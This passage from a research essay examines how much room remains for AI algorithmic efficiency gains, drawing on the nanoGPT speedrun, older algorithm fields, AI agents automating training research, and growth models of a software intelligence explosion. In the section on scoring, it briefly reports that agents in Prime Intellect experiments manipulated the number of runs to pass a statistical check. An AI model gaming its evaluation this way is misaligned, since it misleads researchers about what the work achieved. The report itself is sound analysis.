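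| 22 to 77 | February 2025 to March 2026 | 1.43 minutes | 2.1× | 1.3% |

Contestants found smaller improvements but reported them more often, about four a month in the last period. Training time still fell by almost half in a year, so progress has not leveled off.

Estimates of how much remains depend on how we extrapolate the trend. If every new record keeps cutting the time by 1.3%, another tenfold speedup needs about 170 more records, or three and a half years at four a month. But the savings have been shrinking. Between records 12 and 77, the time fell roughly in proportion to n^−0.68 for record number n. On that curve, the next tenfold speedup requires the total number of records to grow 30-fold, to about 2,300, which would take some 45 years at the same pace. Automated research could produce records much faster than people do, so the number of records is more informative than the number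 of years.

The 31-fold speedup that METR examined is also not a measure of undiscovered methods, because most of it came from methods that already existed. A METR researcher classified all 77 records with the help of an AI model:

| Source of the idea | Combined speedup |
|---|---|
| Taken directly from a paper or software library | 6.7× |
| Existing work with significant changes | 3.0× |
| Invented in the contest | 1.6× |

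Muon alone accounts for about 1.3 of the last figure, which leaves roughly 1.2 for all the other new ideas that 36 contributors produced in almost two years. Record 12, one of the largest steps, came from switching to a newly released attention feature in PyTorch. The contest mostly measured how far Karpathy's starting code lagged behind published research, so a different starting point would have given a different number. *Speedrunning Tabular Foundation Model Pretraining* describes a similar contest for models that make predictions from tables of data, and its record is already 81 times as fast as the baseline.

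But the share of invented ideas has grown. Muon was the only invention among the first 20 records, while a third of the later ones were inventions. We would expect this once contestants had used up the published methods. Their progress then slowed but didn't stop, as the table of records shows.

### How much of the speedup was tuning

A contest on one small task encourages tricks that work only on that task. The project's maintainers agree that some of their methods probably won't work in large models, especially those that impose extra structure on the network, such as capping the scores a model assigns to possible next tokens.

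They also tested how well the gains carry over to larger models. In October 2024 they scaled the version they had then up to 1.5 billion parameters, and it matched the largest GPT-2 on HellaSwag for $233, compared with $576 for Karpathy's baseline. That is a 2.5-fold gain, against a 3.4- to 3.8-fold speedup on the small task at the time, so most of the improvement remained after a twelvefold increase in size. This test is weak evidence about the many smaller records since then, which are more likely to be tuning.

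*Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, a 2026 post by one of the researchers behind *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, compares the speedrun with those earlier experiments. The experiments imply a 2.85-fold gain for small models between 2019 and 2023. Spreading the speedrun's gains evenly over 2019 to 2026 gives a 6.77-fold gain for the same four years. Some of the difference may be tuning to the speedrun, and some may be real improvements that the experiments didn't cover. If all of it were tuning, the speedrun would overstate progress over those four years by a factor of 2.4.

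The post also estimates how many arithmetic operations each record used. Using fewer operations accounts for nearly all of the speedup, and using the chips better accounts for only about 1.1-fold. The gain is mostly algorithmic partly because Karpathy's code already used the chips well, which left little room for improvement there. By January 2025 the contestants needed 0.73 billion tokens of text, where he had needed 10 billion.

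The post concludes that it is "entirely possible" for efficiency to improve by several more orders of magnitude, certainly with larger changes to the network design. The records don't show this. If the curve above holds, even one more order of magnitude within the present approach would take a huge number of small improvements. That many may exist, as the large-stock view holds, but the near-ceiling view seems closer to right about how much a modest effort can gain from them.

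### Older fields of algorithms

Fields with longer histories show how long such improvements can continue. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) compiles data on logic problems, chess and Go, factoring large numbers, physics simulations, optimization for planning and scheduling, and machine learning. Gains from better algorithms were roughly 50% to 100% as large as gains from better hardware. On a logarithmic scale, this would mean that algorithms improve 6- to 32-fold in a decade when hardware improves 32-fold.

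The rates varied widely between fields. Programs in logic-solving contests improved by 5% to 15% a year, depending on the type of problem. Some planning programs doubled in speed every year, or about a thousandfold in a decade. Grace warns that people had drawn attention to the planning programs because they had improved so quickly. She gives more weight to contests whose problems were set in advance, where progress was slower.

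Chess programs also gained around 50 rating points a year for four decades, about half of it from hardware, and Go programs gained about one handicap stone a year for three decades. This is evidence against a strong version of the near-ceiling view. If programmers had soon come close to the best possible chess program for each generation of computers, Stockfish running on a 1994 PC could not have matched Deep Blue.

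Grace found mostly smooth progress on a scale of years, which suggests that the gap closed through many small steps. This supports the idea of a large stock of improvements, but counts against the idea that a single missing insight often holds a field back. The evidence against single missing insights is weaker, because her data cover long-studied fields where progress was easy to measure.

Efficiency in image recognition improved at a similar pace over a shorter period. Hernandez and Brown measured a 44-fold fall in the compute needed to match AlexNet between 2012 and 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year. *True Stories of Algorithmic Improvement* puts the gain from cheaper hardware over the same period at 11-fold. The speedrun's gains, spread over the years since GPT-2, come to 1.6-fold a year. Both cases involve small models and easy targets by current standards, so the figures are evidence of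 how quickly the field improves on a task it has already solved. The field did not get near the efficiency ceiling within a few years in either case, although thousands of people were working on neural networks. Byrnes says the image results might not fit his reading, but that he didn't check.

*True Stories of Algorithmic Improvement* argues that large gains are normal in software, and describes some from the writer's own work. In one, a widely used library counted how often pairs of English and French words occurred together by checking every possible pair against every sentence. With 30,000 words in each language and 100,000 sentences, that takes about 90 trillion checks. The library had overlooked a faster method, looking only at the pairs that occur in each sentence, which takes about 10 million checks, or 9 million times fewer.

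Training a Transformer has no such obvious waste. Most of the work is matrix multiplication, which chip makers and programmers have already optimized heavily, and skipping part of it usually makes the model worse. DeepSeek-V3 skips most of the arithmetic that a dense model of its size would do, but the compute-equivalent gain is only about 2.5 to 4. If language models contain a millionfold waste, it is in how they learn from text rather than in how chips do the arithmetic.

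### The brain as an existence proof

Byrnes argues in *Foom & Doom 1* that the cortex, the outer layer of the brain, is a fairly uniform learning system that starts out nearly random. It consists of about 100 million repeating units, and nobody knows how they work. The design has to be simple enough for the genome to describe, yet the same design let people invent farming, science and rockets. Byrnes concludes that a comparable algorithm must exist, although researchers have spent decades and billions of dollars without finding it.

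Someone who hears or reads 30,000 words a day for 20 years takes in about 220 million words. DeepSeek-V3 trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, around 50,000 times as much text.

It is unclear whether people learn with less compute than large language models. Cotra's central estimate for the compute a brain uses during an upbringing is 10^24 FLOP, a third of DeepSeek-V3's training compute and a twentieth of outside estimates for GPT-4. The brain's speed is very uncertain, though. Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy considered anything from 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second plausible, which gives 10^22 to 10^26 FLOP for the same upbringing. Across that range, GPT-4 would have used anywhere from 2,000 times as much compute as a person to a fifth as much.

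Byrnes guesses that a single gaming card could train a human-level AI with only a thousandth of the compute that developers used for language models in 2022. If he is right, there is a large gap between known and possible methods. A thousandth of the compute used for Google's PaLM is 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP, which would take a fast gaming card about a year at its full speed of about 8 × 10^13 FLOP per second. He bases the guess on his own views about what the brain computes, a question neuroscientists have not settled.

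One objection to the brain comparison is that people learn from much more than words. If the eyes send the brain a million bytes a second, a 20-year-old has taken in about 4 × 10^14 bytes of visual data, seven times the size of DeepSeek-V3's training text. This weakens the claim about data, though people born blind also learn to reason, so sight can't be the whole explanation.

Evolution also contributed to the brain's abilities. The genome holds less than a gigabyte, far too little to store the strengths of the brain's connections, so it can't contain the equivalent of a trained model. But it can specify a good learning rule, useful instincts and what to pay attention to. Cotra estimated that evolution's search took around 10^41 FLOP. Researchers don't have to repeat that search, because they can study the brain or reason their way to the answer, but the estimate illustrates how much computation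 it can take to find a simple result.

Brains and language models also differ in what they can do. A language model can answer questions on law, chemistry and programming in dozens of languages, which no person can do, but people learn a new task from far fewer examples. We can't calculate a compute-equivalent gain for the brain until one matches the other on all tasks.

The brain may also be efficient because of its hardware. It stores memories in the same connections that do the computing, while a chip has to move numbers between memory and processors. A learning algorithm that depends on the brain's design might run badly on today's chips. If so, discovering it would reveal little algorithmic overhang, by the same reasoning that applies to the hardware lottery.

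Despite these caveats, the brain is good evidence that learning from much less data is possible. It is weak evidence about compute and no evidence about how long the discovery would take. Byrnes believes that once a brain-like method does anything impressive, 0 to 30 person-years of further work would be enough to reach superintelligence. This applies the near-ceiling view to a new paradigm, in which people would soon exhaust the improvements but would begin from a much better starting point.

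### EfficientZero and neglected corners

A replacement for an existing method could come from a field that few people are watching. Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky discussed this possibility in November 2021, in a conversation about a new program called EfficientZero. Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, expects AI progress to include large, sudden jumps.

EfficientZero learned to play Atari games from about two hours of play per game. It improved on MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns to predict what will happen in a game and searches ahead for good moves. MuZero trained its predictions only on rewards, estimates of future success and its own choice of moves, which give little information per step. EfficientZero also compared its predicted next state with one computed from the actual next screen, which gives at least a few hundred numbers per step. EfficientZero's average score was 2.7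 times the previous best on this test. The writer Gwern Branwen guessed that MuZero would have needed about four times as much play to match it.

Beth Barnes, an AI safety researcher who took part in the discussion, called the change "a super obvious thing to do", and people had been talking about it since around 2018. Yudkowsky took the result as evidence against Christiano's view, since DeepMind had put a lot of effort into MuZero and still missed an easy gain.

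Christiano answered that hardly anyone had tried to do well on this test. MuZero had not held the record when it came out. A small academic group had set it with a program that already predicted the game's next state but did not search ahead, and combining the two approaches would have beaten both. By his rough estimates, the amount of play needed had fallen fourfold, twofold and fourfold in successive years, so the new result was not far off the trend. The result would have surprised him more if DeepMind had seriously tried the same test and failed.

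Christiano's defence relied on the area having been neglected, which was also Yudkowsky's main point. Yudkowsky replied that the methods leading to human-level AI might come from a similarly neglected area, where nobody had put in much effort since a prototype two years earlier. Christiano thought that anything close to transformative AI would attract at least a thousand times as much work as learning Atari quickly, and that this work would use up most of the easy gains in advance. He was right about which field attracted the investment, since language models have become the most crowded area of AI, but developers in that field still took two years to notice a faulty scaling rule.

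EfficientZero is weaker evidence of an algorithmic overhang than it looks, because its gain is in the amount of play, not in computation. Christiano expected that combining prediction with search would save play but use more compute per step, so the compute-equivalent gain may have been small or even below 1. EfficientZero does show that an idea that takes few resources to try can go unused for about three years when few people are looking for it. Its gain of about fourfold is close to the gains from the other neglected methods.

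### How far away the limit might be

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Forethought, 2025), Davidson and Tom Houlden estimate that the limit of software efficiency is roughly 6 to 16 orders of magnitude beyond the first AI systems that can fully automate AI research. The estimate uses human learning as a milestone and adds an allowance for algorithms that learn better than people do. It covers both improvements to the present approach and replacements for it.

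The estimate depends heavily on the allowance for learning more efficiently than the brain. Suppose the first such system takes 10^28 FLOP to train and the brain uses 10^24 FLOP during a human upbringing. Matching the brain's efficiency would then reduce training compute by four orders of magnitude. Reaching the low end of the range would take a further hundredfold gain, and reaching the high end a further trillionfold gain. The brain is unlikely to be the best possible learner, because it was under pressure to save energy and had to grow from a single cell. But no existing system indicates how much better a learner could be, and uncertainty about the brain's speed could raise or lower the gain from matching it by two orders of magnitude.

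The measured evidence covers a much smaller part of that range. Language models, image recognition and the speedrun each show gains of one or two orders of magnitude over several years on fixed tasks, with no clear end. Gains of six or more orders of magnitude would require either methods that learn very differently from today's models, or small improvements that continue steadily for much longer than anyone has observed in AI.

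## What AI agents have found so far when set to improve training

Progress on the nanoGPT speedrun comes from many small changes, each checked by a short training run, and AI agents can now do this kind of work. An agent is a language model that can edit files, run programs and read the output, and it can work for days with little help. Since 2025 several groups have used agents to improve AI training. The results range from a 1% saving in training Google's Gemini models to a 52-fold speedup of a small test program.

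### The loop and the score it needs

The agents all work in roughly the same way. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes the method for a system built at Google DeepMind. A person supplies a starting program and an evaluator, which is code that runs a candidate program and scores it. The system picks an earlier program from its database, asks a language model to change it, runs the changed program and stores it with its score. High-scoring programs are more likely to be picked for later changes, but the system keeps some variety so that the search doesn't settle on one approach too early.

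Testing a change has to take little compute because most changes fail. In *autoresearch*, a simpler loop that Andrej Karpathy released in 2026 for his nanochat project, the agent edits a training script and keeps the changes that lower the loss. *AutoScientists* (2026), which uses the same task, allows five minutes on one H100 chip per experiment. At a third of the chip's peak speed, that is about 10^17 FLOP, or a thousandth of the compute needed to train a billion-parameter model on 20 billion tokens. AlphaEvolve can use around 100 hours of computing to test each candidate, but only because it needs thousands of proposals rather than the millions its predecessor needed.

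The score also has to be reliable, since training the same model twice with different random starts gives slightly different losses. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, an August 2026 experiment on the speedrun, accepted a new record only if the average loss of eight runs was below 3.27859, although the target was 3.28. The margin of 0.00141 leaves roughly a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing by luck. For normally distributed noise, this corresponds to 3.09 standard errors:

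0.00141 = 3.09 × σ/√8

The loss of a single run therefore has a standard deviation of about σ = 0.0013. If an agent tries 100 useless changes, runs each once and keeps the best, that change will appear to lower the loss by 2.5σ on average, or about 0.003. This is more than twice the margin, so an agent that repeatedly selects changes this way will accumulate ones that do nothing.

Agents can also exploit a weak test. In earlier experiments at the company Prime Intellect, some manipulated the number of runs to pass the statistical check, so the August version used eight fixed random starts and kept the checking program out of the agents' reach.

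### Making the same computation faster

AlphaEvolve's gains in AI training came from code optimization, which does the same arithmetic in less time without changing the training method. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the system found a better way to divide up a large matrix multiplication in Gemini's training code. This made the routine 23% faster and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. These figures imply that the routine took up only about 5% of the training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved no more than that.

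AlphaEvolve also sped up an implementation of FlashAttention by as much as 32.5%, and a scheduling rule it wrote recovers 0.7% of the computing capacity in Google's data centres. These gains are modest, but they didn't have to carry over from a small model to a large one, because the code was already in use at full scale. Google DeepMind says this kind of optimization used to take experts weeks and now takes days of automated experiments.

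Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports much larger speedups on a test that the company gives every new model. The model receives code that trains a small AI model and must make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a 3-fold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to reach 4-fold.

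The comparison shows a large improvement in the models over eleven months. It is weaker evidence of how far people could get, since a person who needs a day for a 4-fold speedup might reach a much higher one in a month. The 52-fold figure also depends on how inefficient the starting code was. Prime Intellect notes that the task runs on ordinary processors rather than AI chips. A 52-fold speedup can't carry over to large training systems, because even perfect use of their chips would make them only two or three times faster.

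Code optimization is also among the first things that agents learn when the reward is speed. *Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train an agent on the speedrun, rewarding progress per unit of time. In the paper's example, the agent wrote a custom GPU routine, compiled part of the code and added a learning-rate warmup. Only the warmup changes how the model learns, and it is a standard setting.

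### Tuning a small model

Karpathy's *autoresearch* mostly tuned hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) and made small repairs. He left an agent running on nanochat for two days, and it ran 700 experiments and found 20 changes that helped (Fortune, 2026), a success rate of about 3%.

Karpathy had already tuned nanochat by hand, so the agent found things he had missed in his own code. The Bitcoin Street Journal's *Karpathy reports 11% improvement in nanochat’s leaderboard time via autoresearch* (2026) mentions two of them: the attention scores lacked a multiplier, and one group of parameters lacked the usual penalty on large values.

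The changes carried over to a larger model. The agent worked on a 12-layer version, and Karpathy then applied all 20 changes to a 24-layer one. According to gu-log's *AI agent started tuning hyperparameters on its own*, their effects added up, and the time to match GPT-2 fell from 2.02 to 1.80 hours. Each change saved about 0.6% on average, roughly half as much as the average recent record in the speedrun. The larger model still costs less than $50 to train at nanochat's prices, so it is far from the scale of a commercial model. The dataset that Karpathy's project adopted earlier the same month had saved about three times as much time as the 20 changes combined.

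*AutoScientists* tried to widen the search by splitting the agents into three teams, one each for the model's architecture, the optimizer and the training schedule. The teams found seven improvements, though one is only a remeasurement of the starting model to allow for noise. The others include a different order for one normalization step, a new scale for some starting weights and a lower cap on the scores the model assigns to tokens.

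### Agents on the nanoGPT speedrun

The speedrun is a harder test, because dozens of people had already spent almost two years on it. Four of its 77 records up to March 2026 credit an AI agent alongside a person. METR graded the originality of every record's main idea, from "shallow" (for example, changing a setting) to "breakthrough" (the optimizer Muon), and rated all four of these shallow or moderate. One agent improved how a routine reads memory, and another raised the lowest learning rate in the schedule. Recent human records were not very different, so four cases can't show that agents have shallower ideas. METR also points out that nobody knows how closely people directed the agents or how many attempts failed. Recursive's automated system has since set a faster record.

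Prime Intellect ran larger experiments on the contest's optimizer track, where the model and data are fixed and the goal is to reach the target loss in as few training steps as possible. *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (May 2026) describes how the company ran two coding agents, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7, for about two weeks. The agents made about 10,000 training runs and used 14,000 hours on H200 chips, which would cost $35,000 at $2.50 an hour. The best result was 2,930 steps, 2% fewer than the human record of 2,990.

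The two agents got their results by combining and tuning other people's ideas. Both could read the contest's public submissions, and the central part of their final recipes was Contra-Muon, a variant of Muon that a human contestant had just proposed. Claude found it only because Prime Intellect had restarted the agent, which made it check for new submissions. In a separate session where Prime Intellect required every idea to be new, neither agent beat the baseline.

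The agents also didn't always adjust the learning rate before testing a new optimizer, a mistake that has delayed human discoveries. In the first session, they gave up on an optimizer called SOAP for this reason. Prime Intellect suspects they dropped it and others too early. The record recipe from the last session used SOAP for some of the weights.

In August the company repeated the experiment with 18 models and 153 runs, each lasting up to eight days on eight H200 chips. This time the agents had no internet access. They started from 3,290 steps, and the best result humans had claimed was 2,600.

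| Model | Fewest steps reached | Share of the gap to the human record closed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2,726 | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2,920 | 54% |
| Kimi K3 | 2,930 | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,018 | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,042 | 36% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 8% |

The ranking is noisy. Two runs of the same model could differ by about 54 steps after a day, and Prime Intellect continued only the most promising run of each model. But Fable 5 and Opus 5 also led when every model was given the same amount of time or the same number of experiments.

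Nearly all the models found the same useful ideas but differed in how they tested them. Weaker models abandoned an approach after one bad run, even when their own programming error had caused it. Stronger models repeated tests with borderline results and retried old failures whenever the training recipe changed. Late in its run, Fable 5 began to test pairs of changes that each made training worse alone but helped together. One of these retests saved 31 steps, an improvement that testing one change at a time would have missed.

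All the successful techniques resembled published methods, and Prime Intellect concluded that no run had produced a fundamentally new one. Much of that literature was presumably in the models' pretraining data, so they may have closed 82% of the gap partly by recalling known methods. The contest counts training steps rather than compute, and some optimizers need more arithmetic per step, so the 17% cut in steps may correspond to a smaller cut in compute.

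Other tests support the view that the model matters most. *Prime Agent* (2026) found that the choice of harness, the software that connects a model to its tools, had little effect on the records compared with the noise. In NanoGPT-Bench, an earlier test that Prime Intellect describes, agents had about 2.7 days on one server and recovered less than 10% of five months of human progress. It is unknown whether any of these recipes would help a large model, and Prime Intellect isn't convinced that methods from such a contest would.

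### Research without a score

Much research has no automatic score. Someone has to choose a question, decide what evidence would settle it and recognize when an approach has failed. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested an agent on this kind of work using two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model for tabular data is given data unlike what it was trained on. The agent, running Claude Opus 4.8, received each paper's central question, $3,000 to spend on model usage, time on graphics chips and six days. The original authors then graded the agent's papers as they would conference submissions.

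They rejected both papers. The persona paper scored 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without help, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing crashing servers. Most of the collaborators surveyed beforehand had not expected this. The agents' starting hypotheses also resembled the authors' early ideas.

The agents' mistakes were mostly errors of judgement. Each agent tried its most ambitious idea first, tested it on a small or artificial dataset and dropped it when the result was poor. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after 5. Automated reviewers then repeatedly rejected the drafts and named many of the faults that the authors later found. The agents responded by adding caveats, and they finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

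Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew an AI system had written them. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures. They had not yet tested Opus 5 or Fable 5, the two models that did best on the speedrun in August.

Agents do much better on open problems that come with a score. Anthropic had a group of Claude agents study whether a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. The score ran from 0%, for a strong model that does no better than its weak supervisor, to 100%, for one trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23% in about a week. The agents reached 97% after 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of compute. However, people had chosen the problem and designed the scoring, and the result did not carry over cleanly to production-sized models.

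In the most recent result, *Athanor* (October 2026), agents ran the entire post-training process, which turns a base model into an assistant, for about $12,000. The clearest remaining limit was the lack of variety in their ideas.

Anthropic also estimated that Claude was "leading" 26% of the company's AI research work in August 2026, but Anthropic's own models made the ratings. If that part of the work took no human time and nothing else sped up, research would go 1.35 times as fast. This is at least consistent with the company's August risk report, which Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) summarises as saying that AI makes research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast.

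### What people had missed for years

AlphaEvolve, an AI agent, found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. The ordinary way takes 64, and Volker Strassen's 1969 method, applied twice, takes 49. This was the first improvement of its kind in 56 years. Some methods with fewer than 49 multiplications already existed, but Novikov and colleagues note that they can't be applied repeatedly to the blocks of a larger matrix, which is where the savings build up. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), AlphaEvolve matched the best known result for 38 of the 54 matrix sizes it tried and improved on it for 14.

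The discovery has no evident use in training. Applied repeatedly, the new method uses a number of multiplications that grows as n^2.792 for matrices of width n, against n^2.807 for Strassen's. At a width of 4,096, that is 12% fewer multiplications. But each one multiplies two complex numbers, which takes at least three multiplications of real numbers, and neural networks use real numbers. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) applied the same system to the theoretical limit on how slowly the number of multiplications can grow, a question even further from practice.

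Agents have also found long-standing inefficiencies in ordinary software. Tobias Lütke, the chief executive of Shopify, used a variant of *autoresearch* on Liquid, a program for web page templates that he created in 2005. Willison reports that dozens of tiny optimizations made it 53% faster. Finding them required trying hundreds of small changes but no new ideas. Agents have found similar but more recent inefficiencies in training code. One of the speedrun agents discovered that compiled code had been ignoring a setting for months without any contestant noticing.

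In published work, AI agents have not found a new training method comparable to normalization or even Muon. The public record is incomplete, since companies may keep their best finds secret, and METR (2026) warns that reports favour successes and that it is hard to compare the agents' contributions with human effort. But agents found no new methods in the two experiments that looked for them most directly, Prime Intellect's session that required new ideas and its 153 runs without internet access.

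The training runs in these loops are also short, which limits what agents can discover from them. A five-minute run would probably have shown the advantage of better starting weights, but it could not have revealed the error in Kaplan's scaling rule. That error hardly mattered in runs below 10^21 FLOP, which is 10,000 times the compute of a five-minute run.

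## How fast automated research could work through the remaining ideas

The AI agents in the last section made small improvements on problems that people had chosen for them. If a later generation could do all AI research without help, better software would let the same chips run more of these AI researchers, so each improvement would speed up the search for the next. But each improvement also leaves fewer ideas, and the remaining ones are usually harder to find. If the speedup outweighs the growing difficulty, progress accelerates on existing hardware, which researchers call a software intelligence explosion. Otherwise, progress slows down even though AI systems do all the work.

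### The standard model

Many forecasts use a version of a growth model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Let A be software efficiency, which doubles whenever the compute needed for a given capability halves, and let X be all the research effort to date. The returns to software research, r, are the number of doublings of A per doubling of X:

A ∝ X^r

Doubling A means multiplying X by 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the one before. At r = 2 that is 1.4 times as much, and at r = 0.7 it is 2.7 times. Once AI systems do all the research on a fixed number of chips, research speed rises in step with A, so it doubles each time A does. Each doubling therefore takes

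2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the last. The doublings get shorter if r is above 1 and longer if it is below 1.

Suppose the undiscovered methods would increase efficiency by a factor of 1,000, or about ten doublings, and that the first doubling takes four months. Doublings in language modelling have usually taken eight months.

| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten |
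|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 1 month | 5 days | 13 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 2.5 months | 6 weeks | 25 months |
| 1 | 1 | 4 months | 4 months | 3.3 years |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 13 months | 4.8 years | 18 years |

A larger stock of remaining ideas adds little time in the fast case but much more in the slow one. With a millionfold stock, the work takes less than two extra weeks at r = 2, but 366 years at r = 0.7.

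In the model, r stays constant until the stock of ideas runs out, and then progress stops abruptly. Nobody knows whether real research would behave this way, but r seems more likely to fall gradually as the easier ideas run out.

The four-month first doubling is also a guess, and all the durations scale with it. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) suggests that once a company's AI systems alone could make as much progress as its human researchers alone, the two together might work ten times as fast as the humans would alone. At that speed, the first doubling would take about 3.5 weeks, the 13 months would fall to under 3 months, and the 18 years to about 3.6 years.

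Another simplification is that twice as many researchers get twice as much done. In Jones's original equation, which Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) sets out, progress depends on the number of researchers L raised to a power λ of at most 1, because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work:

rate of progress = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

Here δ is the productivity of each researcher, β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and r is λ/β. The table assumes λ = 1. With λ = 0.5, which accounts for duplicated work, and the same values of r, ten doublings take 21 months at r = 2 and about 7 years at r = 0.7. Duplication therefore narrows the gap between the fast and slow cases, but the gap remains large.

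### Estimates of r

Since no company has automated its research completely, people estimate r from the record of human research. If software efficiency and research effort both grow at steady rates, then

r = ln(yearly growth in efficiency) / ln(yearly growth in effort)

If both triple every year, r is 1. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham of METR and eight co-authors, collects estimates of both rates. Each year, staff numbers at leading AI companies grew two- to threefold and the world's stock of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold. The table applies the formula to several published rates of software progress.

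| Yearly gain in software efficiency | r if effort doubles each year | r if effort triples each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5× (pretraining, small runs) | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 2.5× (pretraining, the largest runs) | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| 3× (pretraining, Ho and colleagues) | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 10× (all training, Epoch AI's guess) | 3.3 | 2.1 |

The range includes both the 13-month and the 18-year case. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* explains that growth can become hyperbolic when returns are above 1, with each doubling arriving sooner than the last, while progress gradually slows when they are below 1. The estimates Epoch AI reviewed in 2026 fall on both sides of 1.

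Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, compared software progress in several fields of computing with growth in the number of researchers. They concluded that software had probably improved faster than effort had grown, which would put r above 1. They also argued that existing estimates were too low because those estimates were based on only threefold progress a year, the rate that Ho and colleagues found for pretraining.

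Epoch AI accepts this and expects its own guess of tenfold a year to raise r "several-fold". By the formula above, r only about doubles, because it depends on the logarithm of the rate. That would still cut the time for ten doublings from 3.3 years to about a year. But the interval around the tenfold guess, 2- to 50-fold, gives an r anywhere from 0.6 to 3.6 if research effort triples each year. Progress may also have sped up only recently, when companies began spending heavily on training after pretraining, and research effort presumably grew faster then too. Based on these data, r is probably somewhat above 1 but could be well below it.

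### Whether the feedback is strong enough today

The standard model starts after full automation. Cunningham and colleagues asked instead whether AI's present contribution to research is large enough to keep progress accelerating with no growth in staff or chips. Their condition has three factors:

r × (response of research effort to AI capability) × (response of capability to software efficiency) > 1

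They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests into one number. Multiplying a model's training compute by about 2.7 raises its score by roughly 6.5 points, and they assumed that better software has the same effect as more compute. They set r to 1 because software efficiency and research effort had both tripled each year. Progress is then self-sustaining if one more point on the index raises research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

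The estimate is rough because it is based on almost no direct data about research productivity. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI sped up engineering. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher on the index than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In a survey about Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 4^(1/16) = 1.09, or 9% per point, well below 15%.

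The survey figure is probably too high, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge. Technical workers in a METR survey reported a gain of only 1.4- to 2-fold, which works out to 2% to 4% per point. Engineering is also only part of research, so research as a whole speeds up less than engineering does.

The 15% threshold is just as uncertain. If software efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold, r rises to 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%. Anthropic's survey figure would then exceed the threshold, but METR's still would not. However, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Research effort may therefore now be growing much faster than threefold a year, which would make r lower for the same rate of progress.

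The finding that the feedback is too weak seems reasonable for the period since early 2025, but it is a poor basis for a forecast. Cunningham and colleagues expect research to keep becoming more responsive to AI capability, since moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did. In a separate note, two of them called the calibration "very loose" and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration (METR, 2026). *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) derives a similar threshold and finds that AI research can cross it before any acceleration is visible, and that progress can be rapid without crossing it.

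### Experiments take chips and time

Automated researchers need chips for their experiments as well as for their own computation. According to one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into final training runs, and the rest went into experiments and other development work. If better software gave a company ten times as many automated researchers but no more chips for experiments, research would speed up less than tenfold.

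If instead doubling the number of AI researchers without adding chips makes research only 41% faster (a factor of √2), each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r − 0.5) times as long as the last. Progress then accelerates only if r exceeds 2. If r is exactly 2, every doubling takes four months, and the thousandfold stock lasts 40 months instead of 13.

The bottleneck would be even tighter if labour and compute were strong complements, so that more of one is worth little without more of the other. Each extra researcher would then speed up research less than the last, and the feedback would die out. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu point out in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that the bottleneck objection depends on this assumption, and that the assumption is far from obvious. They tried to test it using changes in the relative prices of labour and compute. Cunningham's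 paper, which they both co-wrote, describes their findings as inconclusive.

Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms have made experiments more efficient in the past, so the same chips can run more of them as software improves. If that efficiency rose fully in step with A, the original formula would hold. This argument works for experiments that only need to reach a certain level of capability, but not for testing whether a method still helps in a run of 10^26 FLOP, which takes about 10^26 FLOP however good the software is. Epoch AI notes that Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas look good in small runs but not in large ones.

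Time is a separate limit. In the r = 2 case, the tenth doubling takes five days, while training a leading model takes months. Forethought shows mathematically that growth can't run away towards infinity unless the time for each cycle of the feedback loop shrinks rapidly towards zero, though growth can still be very fast without that.

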